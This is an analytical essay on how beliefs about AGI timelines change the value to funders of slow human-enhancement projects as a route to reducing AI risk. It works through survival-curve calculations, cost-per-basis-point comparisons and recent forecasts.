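The second factor covers both the chance that AGI would otherwise end in catastrophe and the chance that enhanced people could prevent it. The third is included because other donors, companies and governments also fund the research. This factor can be zero even if the project succeeds. For example, if strong enhancement needs both mature lab-grown eggs and better polygenic scores, and the eggs will take ten years longer than the scores, a grant that improves the scores does not make enhancement arrive sooner.

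### Forty years instead of fifty

Benson-Tilsen's usual example is a speed-up that ends the danger in year 40 instead of year 50. If the first enhanced children began research 25 years after the grant, as in the fast timeline for reprogenetics, they would have 15 years to solve the problem by year 40.

The *FAQ* assumes that AGI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has the same chance of arriving each year. If that chance is 5 per cent, the probability of no AGI by year 40 is 0.95^40, or 12.9 per cent, and by year 50 it is 7.7 per cent. Finishing a project in year 40 instead of year 50 therefore raises the chance of finishing before AGI by 5.2 percentage points. With a yearly chance of 10 per cent, which the *FAQ* calls extremely aggressive, the gain is about one point.

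The same method quantifies Benson-Tilsen's objection that a funder should decide differently if the chance of AGI within 20 years is 40 per cent rather than 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, the chance of no AGI is 10 per cent after 20 years and 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1) after 40. At 40 per cent, it is 60 per cent after 20 years and 36 per cent after 40. The table gives the results, along with those for a much less worried donor. The figures are illustrations, not forecasts, based for now on the assumption that catastrophe is certain without the technology and that the technology would certainly prevent it.

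| Chance of AGI within 20 years | Yearly chance | Median arrival | No AGI by year 40 | No AGI by year 50 | Gain from finishing in year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.9% | 6 years | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.7 points |
| 64% | 5.0% | 14 years | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 40% | 2.5% | 27 years | 36.0% | 27.9% | 8.1 points |
| 10% | 0.5% | 132 years | 81.0% | 76.8% | 4.2 points |

The speed-up is worth about twelve times as much to the 40 per cent funder as to the 90 per cent funder, so Benson-Tilsen is right that the number should affect the decision. But longer timelines don't always make a speed-up more valuable. Enhanced researchers would be ready in year 50 without any help, and the donor in the last row thinks AGI will probably arrive long after that. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, the gain is greatest, at 8.2 points, when that chance is about 2.2 per cent.

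The gain also depends on when the project would succeed. If the same ten-year speed-up moved success from year 35 to year 25, the 90 per cent funder would gain 3.8 percentage points instead of 0.7, and the 40 per cent funder would gain 11.9. The ratio between their gains would fall from twelve to about three.

Benson-Tilsen had built a more detailed model in a blog post, *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022). He supposed that for 20 years after someone develops a method of enhancement, the enhanced people have no chance of solving alignment. They then go through ten stages of research, one after another, which take two years each on average. The whole process averages 40 years but can be shorter or longer. With a 5 per cent yearly chance of AGI, he found these reductions in the chance of catastrophe:

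| Years until enhancement starts | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| 5 instead of 10 | 2.3 points |
| 5 instead of 15 | 4.2 points |
| 10 instead of 15 | 1.8 points |
| 10 instead of 20 | 3.2 points |

If the yearly chance of AGI were only 3 per cent, starting in 10 years instead of 15 would be worth 3.1 points, compared with 1.8 in his model. Uncertainty about how long the research takes makes little difference. If it took exactly 40 years, starting in 5 years instead of 15 would be worth 4.0 points, compared with 4.2.

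From such calculations he drew a rule of thumb that starting *n* years sooner cuts the risk by roughly *n*/2 or *n*/3 per cent, so starting ten years sooner would cut it by 3 to 5 points. The rule suits someone who gives AGI a 5 per cent chance each year, but it greatly overstates the gain for the 90 per cent funder, which is 0.7 points. Benson-Tilsen was more cautious in *New cause area*. For someone with a median under 15 years, he estimated that finishing in year 40 instead of year 50 would gain "like a percentage point or something". He added that some of the assumptions behind the 2022 model were rather questionable.

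He also points out in the *FAQ* that if humanity has only one long-term solution, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as making a pause last a year longer, because either change puts the solution one year earlier relative to AGI. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, moving success from year 41 to year 40 raises the chance that it comes before AGI by about 0.6 percentage points. If there are several possible solutions, the extra year of pause is worth more, because it would help all of them and faster enhancement would help only one.

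### Why the tail can matter more than the median

Few people believe that AGI has a constant yearly chance of arriving, although the assumption is convenient. Someone may think that current methods will probably lead to AGI soon, but that if they don't, the missing ideas could take generations to find. Suppose a donor gives an 80 per cent probability to a fast scenario with a median arrival time of 7 years, and 20 per cent to a slow one with a median of 60 years. The donor's overall median is about 9 years, which is a short timeline by almost any standard.

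For this donor, success in year 40 instead of year 50 is worth about 2.3 points. The slow scenario accounts for 1.4 of them (59 per cent), although the donor gives it only a 20 per cent probability. In the fast scenario, AGI has almost certainly arrived before year 40, so the speed-up rarely matters.

This doesn't mean that a long tail always makes enhancement more valuable. A donor with the same 9-year median and a constant yearly chance would gain slightly more, about 2.6 points. The difference is in what happens when the near-term forecast changes. Suppose that new evidence persuades the first donor that the fast scenario has a median of 3 years instead of 7:

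| Donor's belief | Overall median | Gain from finishing in year 40 instead of year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on a 7-year median, 20% on a 60-year median | 9.2 years | 2.3 points |
| Constant yearly chance | 9.2 years | 2.6 points |
| 80% on a 3-year median, 20% on a 60-year median | 4.1 years | 1.4 points |
| Constant yearly chance | 4.1 years | 0.1 points |

The overall median has more than halved, but the donor whose AGI forecast has a tail still keeps over half of the gain, while the donor who assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI loses nearly all of it. Two people who both expect AGI in about four years can therefore disagree by a factor of fourteen about the value of the same project. The tail matters more the later the project finishes. With an overall median of 9 years, success in year 60 instead of year 70 would be worth 1.2 points to the donor with a tail and 0.6 points to the other.

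A funder who sees a 90 per cent chance of AGI within 20 years therefore has to decide how to spread the other 10 per cent over later years. The constant chance in the first table puts only 0.7 of those ten percentage points between years 40 and 50. Spreading them evenly over years 20 to 60 would put 2.5 points in that decade. News about next year's AI models may not help much in choosing between these two spreads, because it bears mostly on the fast scenario.

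Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT (2023), reached a similar practical conclusion in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He recommended working for worlds in which AGI comes in 20 or 50 years as well as for those in which it comes within ten. The probability of AGI arriving that late is a separate question, and a donor who puts it at 2 per cent instead of 20 would lose most of the expected gain from those worlds.

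### What the calculation leaves out

The formula leaves out any benefit from enhancement before it succeeds. One possible early benefit is a weaker public case for building AGI. In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen says this effect is presumably not very large, because many people who build AI probably want money, power or status and would find another justification. A small effect could still be worth having. If it lowered the yearly chance of AGI from 5 per cent to 4.9, the probability of reaching year 40 without AGI would rise by about half a percentage point, a tenth of the gain from the ten-year speed-up.

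One commenter on the *FAQ* suggested another early benefit of reprogenetics. The commenter argued that falling birth rates are a motive for building AGI, because people fear economic decline, and that reprogenetics might encourage larger families by making healthy children more likely. Benson-Tilsen thought this plausible as a small factor. The commenter acknowledged that reprogenetics could instead lower birth rates if it were expensive, since parents who couldn't afford it might decide not to have children at all. Neither offered evidence of the effect's size.

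The model's omission of possible harms from enhancement is more serious. In 2022, Benson-Tilsen assumed that the date of AGI doesn't depend on the enhancement project, although *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives reasons why it might. Suppose that enhanced people work on alignment for 20 years before they succeed, and that other enhanced people double the yearly chance of AGI from 5 to 10 per cent during those years. The gain from finishing in year 40 instead of year 50 then falls from 5.2 points to 1.7. It stays positive because an early AGI is no more dangerous than a late one in the model. If other research would make AGI safer over time, hastening AGI would add to the risk, and the project could do more harm than good.

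The survival curve also covers only the arrival of AGI, so it leaves out any catastrophe that enhanced people might cause. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* describes one way this could happen quickly. A large enhanced population could grow exponentially by spending much of the wealth it created on producing more enhanced people. The essay adds that the necessary technologies are still very far from ready on that scale.

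Dangers other than AI persist while a slow project matures. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) defines total existential risk as the cumulative probability of an existential catastrophe from any source, and examines which arrival date for superintelligent AI would minimise it. Nuclear war, pandemics and other non-AI dangers probably reduce the value of an enhancement project only slightly. If together they had a one in 1,000 chance of ending civilisation each year, the chance over 40 years would be about 4 per cent, and the project's value would fall by roughly that proportion.

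Changes in the yearly chance of AGI can make a much bigger difference. Suppose two donors each see an 11 per cent chance of no AGI by year 40. The first expects a 15 per cent chance each year for a decade, then 2 per cent a year for a long period. The second expects 2 per cent a year for 30 years, then 15 per cent a year permanently. Finishing in year 40 instead of year 50 is worth 2.0 points to the first donor and 8.6 to the second. A speed-up is valuable when AGI, if it hasn't already arrived, is likely to arrive during the years saved. Donors who believe that the current surge of investment in AI will either produce AGI soon or stall are closer to the first case.

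### The price of a percentage point

Benson-Tilsen writes in the *FAQ* that lowering existential risk by a percentage point is very valuable. A critic commenting on *New cause area* found his argument about the ten-year speed-up only partly convincing, because it loses most of its force on shorter timelines and working directly on alignment seemed more tractable. The two positions are compatible, because a project can reduce risk and still be a poor use of money if another would reduce it more for the same price.

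NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, explains the difference with a pair of headphones. Good headphones are worth at least $6,000 to him in better concentration and mental health, but he would be foolish to pay that much when he can buy an excellent pair for under $500. In the same way, a donor who values the future very highly should still look for the cheapest reduction in risk. He gives prices per basis point, which is a hundredth of a percentage point:

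- About $5.4 million is a price that donors should be eager to pay. He got this figure by asking what the existential-risk community would pay per basis point if it spent all its money and eliminated the risk completely.
- Technical AI safety research costs somewhere between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion. He based this on guesses about how many people work in the field, what they cost and how much risk they have removed.
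- One respondent to a forum question in 2021 suggested $100 million to $1 billion, from a gut feeling about the grants then available.
- About $3 billion is the most that any project should cost. He derived it from an imaginary programme that employs tens of millions of people for decades.

NunoSempere wrote the analysis for SoGive, a charity evaluator, several years before he posted it in July 2026. Under his method, the acceptable price rises when donors have more money, so $5.4 million is probably too strict a limit now. However, efforts to slow down AI may be cheaper still. A commenter on *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* claimed they could easily cost as little as $1 million per basis point, but gave no calculation. A funder who believed this would hold all other work to a demanding standard.

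At $5.4 million per basis point, enhancement is competitive if it costs less than $540 million per percentage point of risk removed; at $1 million per basis point, the limit is $100 million. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a programme brings success forward from year 50 to year 40, that the technology has a 10 per cent chance of averting catastrophe, and that a $3 million grant accounts for a twentieth of the speed-up. For the 40 per cent funder, the grant removes 8.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.04 percentage points of risk. That is 4 basis points, worth about $22 million at $5.4 million each, which is well above the grant's cost. For the 90 per cent funder, it removes about a third of a basis point, worth $1.8 million, so the grant is not worth making.

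In this example, a funder can accept everything else Benson-Tilsen says about enhancement, agree that the grant would reduce existential risk, and still reasonably reject it only because AGI will probably arrive too soon. The decision could easily change with a different estimate of the technology's chance of averting catastrophe. If that chance were 20 per cent, the grant would be worth $3.7 million to the 90 per cent funder, more than it costs.

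The calculation can also be reversed to find how much time the money must save at a given price. The next table again uses $3 million, the middle of the range for SFF's 2026 enhancement round, and the 10 per cent chance of averting catastrophe. It assumes that success would otherwise come in year 50.

| Donor's belief | Time saved to match $1 million per basis point | To match $5.4 million | To match $100 million |
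|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of AGI within 20 years | 5.8 years | 17 months | 1 month |
| 80% on a 7-year median, 20% on a 60-year median | 19 months | 3.6 months | 6 days |
| 40% chance of AGI within 20 years | 5 months | 4 weeks | 2 days |

It seems very unlikely that $3 million could bring strong reprogenetics forward by nearly six years. A speed-up of a few weeks is much more plausible, for example if the money let a laboratory start an important experiment sooner. The cases in between are harder to judge, and Benson-Tilsen conceded in 2022 that someone might doubt whether anyone could accelerate such a plan by 5 or 10 years. Delays elsewhere could also cancel the benefit, such as when a laboratory saves four weeks but then has to wait for a regulator that meets once a year.

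Timelines also affect the value of the alternatives, though not equally. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* argues that, for charities that help people now, the chance that AGI arrives first lowers the value of slow projects, and if it is large enough, fast projects become the most cost-effective. A safety tool that will be ready in three years has a 93 per cent chance of preceding AGI according to the 40 per cent funder, and 71 per cent according to the 90 per cent funder. For a solution from enhancement that will be ready in year 40, the figures are 36 per cent and 1 per cent. Moving from the first belief to the second reduces the tool's chance of being in time by about a quarter and enhancement's by 97 per cent.

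A project's value depends only partly on whether it produces results before AGI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends that donors also consider how much their money would change the outcome in each scenario. Benson-Tilsen thinks very short timelines leave few ways to prevent a catastrophe, unless alignment turns out to be easy. One commenter on the *FAQ*, who expects AGI sooner than Benson-Tilsen does, accepted his case for enhancement except for people who think today's researchers can still do something useful about an early AGI.

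Disagreement about the cost of AI safety research may matter more than the date of AGI. Raising the chance of AGI within 20 years from 40 to 90 per cent divides the value of the speed-up by twelve, but NunoSempere's upper estimate of what safety research costs per basis point is almost 700 times his lower one. For a funder who believes the 90 per cent figure, the $3 million enhancement grant would cost about $9 million per basis point. That funder should clearly prefer safety research at NunoSempere's lower estimate, but should prefer enhancement if safety research costs even $50 million per basis point.

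## How confident can a funder be that AGI is near?

If a funder thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of AGI within 20 years, that leaves a 10 per cent chance that enhanced children could grow up and do research before it arrives. Published forecasts imply that the chance of AGI taking more than 20 years is anywhere from about 4 per cent to well over half.

### The newest forecasts

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, contains separate forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead. They forecast when someone will build an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They also forecast AGI, which they define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Halstead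 gives a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. Kokotajlo expects one sooner, and the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median for it had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A reader of the August update put Kokotajlo's median for AGI less than two and a half years away. All the August forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude government action to slow it.

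The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). It defined AGI as an AI system on the market that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

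The median date of 2050 leaves out the 20 per cent chance that the panel does not agree this century. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 to account for this gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, with an overall median of about 2057.

The forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, falls in between. In July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed a date of October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with about 1,900 forecasters. To qualify, a system must, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test against questioners trying to expose it and assemble a model car from instructions. The October 2032 date is close to the median of 2033 among the AI safety leaders surveyed in February.

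| Forecast | Event | Median | Chance it has not happened by the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder, if nobody slows AI down | Before 2030 | about 4% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 | about 12% |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | about 2057 | about 69% |
| Benson-Tilsen, 2023 | AGI by his own definition | about 2075 | about 85% |

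The last column contains extrapolations, since none of these forecasters gave a figure for 2045. Halstead's estimate of the chance that there is no automated coder halves between 2030 and 2035, and the table assumes that it keeps halving every five years. The table assumes a constant yearly chance for Metaculus and a straight line between the published dates for the panel. Benson-Tilsen's row uses the rough numbers he gave as TsviBT in 2023, which were a 3 to 10 per cent chance within 10 to 15 years and another 40 to 45 per cent over the following 45 years. He said he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would take. The 2045 cut-off favours enhancement, because even in the fast case for reprogenetics the first researchers start work in 2052.

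### Why the dates are decades apart

Different definitions of AGI seem to explain little of the gap. Kokotajlo expects AI to match top experts decades before the panel expects it to beat the 90th-percentile professional, which is a lower standard. The panel's date also allows for regulation, high running costs and the time its members would take to agree, but these seem more likely to add years than decades.

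Much of the difference between forecasts comes from how much people expect AI to speed up AI research. In the AI Futures Project's model, better AI speeds up further AI progress. Someone who expects this feedback loop to be weak, or to be held up by slow experiments and the need for new chips, will give a later date from the same evidence.

People also disagree about what test results mean. Epoch AI, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, who has argued for multi-decade timelines. The important difference is that Erdil considers benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, weaker evidence of progress towards human-level AI than Lifland does, so a high score won't settle their disagreement.

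*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A funder who cites the panel's 2050 date is therefore citing a middle estimate from experts who disagree. Even Kokotajlo and Lifland, who share a model and most of their data, have forecasts that haven't converged as Kokotajlo's date approaches. When a reader pointed this out, Lifland agreed that it was somewhat concerning.

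### Measured progress in 2025 and 2026

METR measures how long software tasks take skilled people, then estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates this length at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and just over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

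AI models improved faster than the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest task that any model completed 80 per cent of the time was about 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos. The median expert expected this figure to reach eight hours in 2030. If it doubles about every four months, as the UK AI Security Institute found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), it will reach eight hours around the end of 2026.

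METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure task lengths above 16 hours. They are also software tasks, which are easier to score than most work. The AI Futures Project used to base its forecasts on these measurements but now gives them less weight, because it isn't clear what task length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would.

Models have improved just as quickly on tests meant to last for years. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve, the best score rose from 0.5 per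 cent in March to 62.7 per cent in September. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software features that OpenAI had designed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published both September scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI.

The AI Futures Project now relies most on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Estimates of the present uplift differ widely. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April 2026, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because enthusiastic users of AI were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo settles on 2. He assumes that the uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one must therefore grow from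 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table repeats the calculation from August 2026 with other values, including an invented doubling time of 12 months.

| Present uplift | Automated coder if the doubling time is 5 months | If it is 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | May 2029 | March 2033 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2030 |
| 4 | September 2027 | April 2029 |

Even the slowest case gives 2033. How much AI helps today therefore matters less than whether the uplift keeps growing until it reaches 20, and nobody has observed an uplift close to that.

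Coding is also only part of AI research. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic claimed that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

### Benson-Tilsen against Demski

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Benson-Tilsen debated AGI timelines with Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. Both want AGI research to stop. Demski began by giving a 50 to 60 per cent chance that AI able to do almost anything better than people would exist by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave AI companies' current work less than a 4 per cent chance of producing AGI by then, and elsewhere in the discussion put his own figure at 1 or 0.5 per cent.

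Demski first argued that it would be odd if progress stopped just as models reached human level, since GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary-school pupil in 2018 and GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023. Benson-Tilsen replied that stopping there wouldn't be odd, because models learn from text that humans wrote. Demski accepted that this reply defeated his argument as stated.

His better argument was that companies keep finding training methods with higher limits. A model that only imitates text can do no better than the people who wrote it. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. More recently, companies have trained models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and on those problems a model can go beyond what any person could write or judge.

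Benson-Tilsen thinks general intelligence needs several ideas about algorithms, and he sees no strong evidence that researchers have found most of them. Evolution needed an immense search to produce general intelligence. He thinks a language model gets its concepts mainly from human writing, whereas a child forms its own concept of a chair and then attaches the word to it. He also thinks that when a model does something impressive, people conclude that it is more intelligent than they thought but fail to conclude that the task required less general intelligence than they thought.

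Demski agreed that the models of 2025 were weak on new problems. He had found that one model could explain textbook category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, flawlessly but made basic mistakes when asked to apply it in a slightly new way. He thought larger models and better training could fix this. He cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers matched GPT-2 with models trained on about as much language as a person learns from. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 is far worse than later models.

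They also disagreed about whether AI must be creative to bring about AGI. Demski argued that AI research has lacked the labour to turn ideas into working programs. A professor's vision might take several generations of students 30 years to build. If AI cut that to a few weeks, people could try every neglected idea, even if the AI contributed none of its own. Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI would speed up the research that matters, but doubted it would do so by much more than a factor of two. He thinks most researchers never have the kind of idea needed, and a lucky one has just one in a lifetime.

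Demski's forecast was also unusually concentrated before 2030. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing about 3.5-fold a year, and he expected cost and electricity to end that growth between 2028 and 2030. After that, the yearly chance of superintelligence would fall sharply. He thought larger training runs alone gave no more than a 10 per cent chance by July 2030. Any higher chance depended on further changes in training method, and companies had made a major change only about every two years. After working through this step by step, he lowered his estimate to about 30 per cent.

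Benson-Tilsen objected to the sharp fall in the yearly chance of superintelligence after 2030, because resources and ideas often take longer than expected to have their effect. This disagreement matters less for a slow project than it seems to. Demski's final position leaves a 70 per cent chance of no superintelligence by 2030 and a lower yearly chance afterwards, so, like the belief of the donor who combines a fast scenario with a slow one, it can leave a good deal of probability for the 2040s and later.

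Demski and Benson-Tilsen never agreed on whether models were already slightly creative. Demski cited an experiment in which a model that had seen only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen thought the model had merely attached a name to a concept it already had. Demski worried that sceptics would keep redefining creativity as whatever AI couldn't yet do.

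### Testing the sceptics

Benson-Tilsen dislikes benchmarks as a test of his view, because they favour short tasks with clear answers. But he did name three things that language models probably wouldn't do within a few years:

- invent many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own
- do insightful science without help
- match the models of 2025 after training on 300 times less data (he later thought 1,000 or 3,000 might be a better figure).

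Another sceptic of short timelines, commenting on the exchange, offered a test that is easier to apply. He thought language models' main weakness was acting over long periods, since Claude had run a small vending-machine business badly and struggled to finish a Pokémon game. He said he would change his mind if models could handle realistic software tasks of 8 to 16 hours. By METR's measure, they passed that mark in less than a year. He could still object that METR's tasks are tidier than real work and that the models fail half the time. Benson-Tilsen had already said that he expected this kind of progress and didn't consider it strong evidence that AGI was near.

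Progress in mathematics is harder for Benson-Tilsen to set aside. Demski complained in 2025 that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a hidden, basic logical error. In October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step, though OpenAI says the others could contain errors. Models can now clearly do more than repeat textbooks. However, Benson-Tilsen's test requires new concepts, and a model can prove a new theorem with concepts that people supplied. Mathematicians will need time to decide whether the manuscripts contain any ideas they want to adopt.

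There is less evidence on whether AI can do science independently. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Halstead cites unpublished tests in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. However, those tests covered only tasks with checkable answers, and two case studies are too few to settle the question.

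On balance, a sceptic who relied on AI's inability to plan, persist or prove anything new should have shortened their timelines considerably since 2025. Benson-Tilsen's claim that important ideas are missing has not been refuted, partly because it implies so little about what AI will do in the meantime. It is a good reason to keep some probability on a late AGI, but it doesn't justify putting the chance of AGI by 2030 at 1 per cent. That estimate would require confidence that the missing ideas exist, are hard and won't be found with AI's help.

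### Copied dates

Demski said that his timelines depended on whom he had talked to most recently. His median was decades away after conversations with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after conversations with Kokotajlo. Other forecasters also set their dates by reference to one another. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then looked more closely at his numbers, moved nearer to Lifland and remarked that his views weren't very stable. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months for coding uplift, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, although his own reading of the data suggested about three and a half months.

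Forecasters can improve their forecasts by deferring to one another, but this makes their agreement less informative. If *n* forecasters are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2. A funder who has heard ten people in the same circle predict AGI in 2030 may therefore have little more evidence than one of them could provide.

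The same caution applies when different methods agree. Kokotajlo was struck that task lengths, coding uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date for an automated coder. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the group may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. Kokotajlo also cites the group's finding that AI is advancing 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in AI 2027, its 2025 scenario of rapid automation. That is encouraging, but the group was grading its own scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's dates were similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, so the title is misleading if read as the whole group's considered view.

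Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT, warned that funders can get caught in a similar loop. If everyone says AGI is near, people stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding. Funders then see few good slow projects, which doesn't trouble them because they think AGI is near.

### Failed forecasts in both directions

A funder would also be mistaken to dismiss short timelines because AGI didn't arrive by earlier predicted dates. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their AGI dates back during 2025, then brought them forward in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. A funder who took the first change as the start of a trend towards later dates would have been wrong within months.

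Cautious forecasters have been wrong too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three well-known benchmarks. In 2025 its panel's median forecast was a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous and very hard problems in mathematics. OpenAI has since claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of these problems. If mathematicians accept a solution, that forecast will look far too slow.

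These errors are a reason to move the panel's AGI date earlier, but it isn't clear by how much. Models mastered the three benchmarks sooner than those forecasters expected without reaching AGI, as Benson-Tilsen's argument about impressive tasks would imply. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years, but none seemed especially reliable.

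If AGI doesn't arrive soon, later years will become more important. The AI Futures Project says it might become less confident if progress disappoints, partly because it projects that computing power and human labour will grow more slowly in later years, which would spread the remaining probability over more years.

A funder can combine the views by weighting them. With 80 per cent on Halstead's forecast and 20 per cent on the expert panel's, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2045 is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 69, or about 17 per cent. To get below 10 per cent, the funder has to weight the panel at less than about 9 per cent. Someone who has watched the panel underestimate progress might do that. But Halstead's 4 per cent is for an automated coder, which he expects before AGI, and is conditional on nobody slowing AI down. A funder who allows for either point will find it hard to justify less than 10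 per cent, and someone who takes the panel seriously could reasonably say 30 per cent.

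## Should funders concentrate on short timelines or spread their money?

A funder who sees a 10 to 30 per cent chance that AGI comes late still has to decide how much of the budget to spend on that scenario. The share could match the probability, or it could be close to zero if money does far more good in the scenario where AGI comes soon.

Ord (2026) argued in *Broad Timelines* that most people should have a wide distribution that covers both short and long timelines. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median forecast for its arrival is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. If it arrives in 2035, he wrote, different companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters want. Plans designed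 for the companies and governments of 2026 would lose much of their value, but research fields and organisations founded now would have had time to mature.

Ord used the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He sees a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so writing the book keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. He guessed that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for timelines.

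Enhancement loses much more than a book does. Interpolating between Ord's median and the top of his interval gives roughly a one in three chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by 2052, when enhanced researchers could first start work in the fast case for reprogenetics. The chance falls to about one in four by year 40. Ord leaves enhancement off his list of worthwhile slow projects. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with 80,000 Hours, he cites the absence of genetically enhanced people as proof that moral norms can stop a technology.

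Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied to the post that he agreed with many of Ord's points but thought most people should focus on short timelines. He puts a 25 per cent chance on the full automation of AI research within two and a half years, and 50 per cent within five. His main argument is that a given amount of work or money changes the outcome more if AGI comes soon. By "most people" he meant most of the available labour, weighted by its quality, so his advice is mainly about where people should work and applies less directly to donors.

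### Do short timelines have more leverage?

Greenblatt's first reason is that preparation for an early AGI is more neglected. A Forethought note gives this some support, arguing that if AGI takes until 2045, governments and other donors will have had many more years to notice the danger and pay to reduce it, so today's donors are less likely to be needed. However, the same note argues that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, people will be scarcer than money. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to use well without time to train researchers or build new organisations, so a field that is short of people may still have little use for another donor.

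The expected growth in funding also helps enhancement less than other work. A larger AI safety community in 2045 could hire more people to test that year's models, but it could not hire enhanced 20-year-old researchers unless someone had funded the science decades earlier.

Ord thought professionals in AI safety already hedge strongly against early AI and may even be betting on it. One commenter disagreed and said the field puts too much into solving alignment and too little into delaying AGI. The commenter added that research on problems other than alignment usually assumes there will be time to use the results. If the commenter is right, donors could spend heavily on AI safety without being well prepared for an early AGI.

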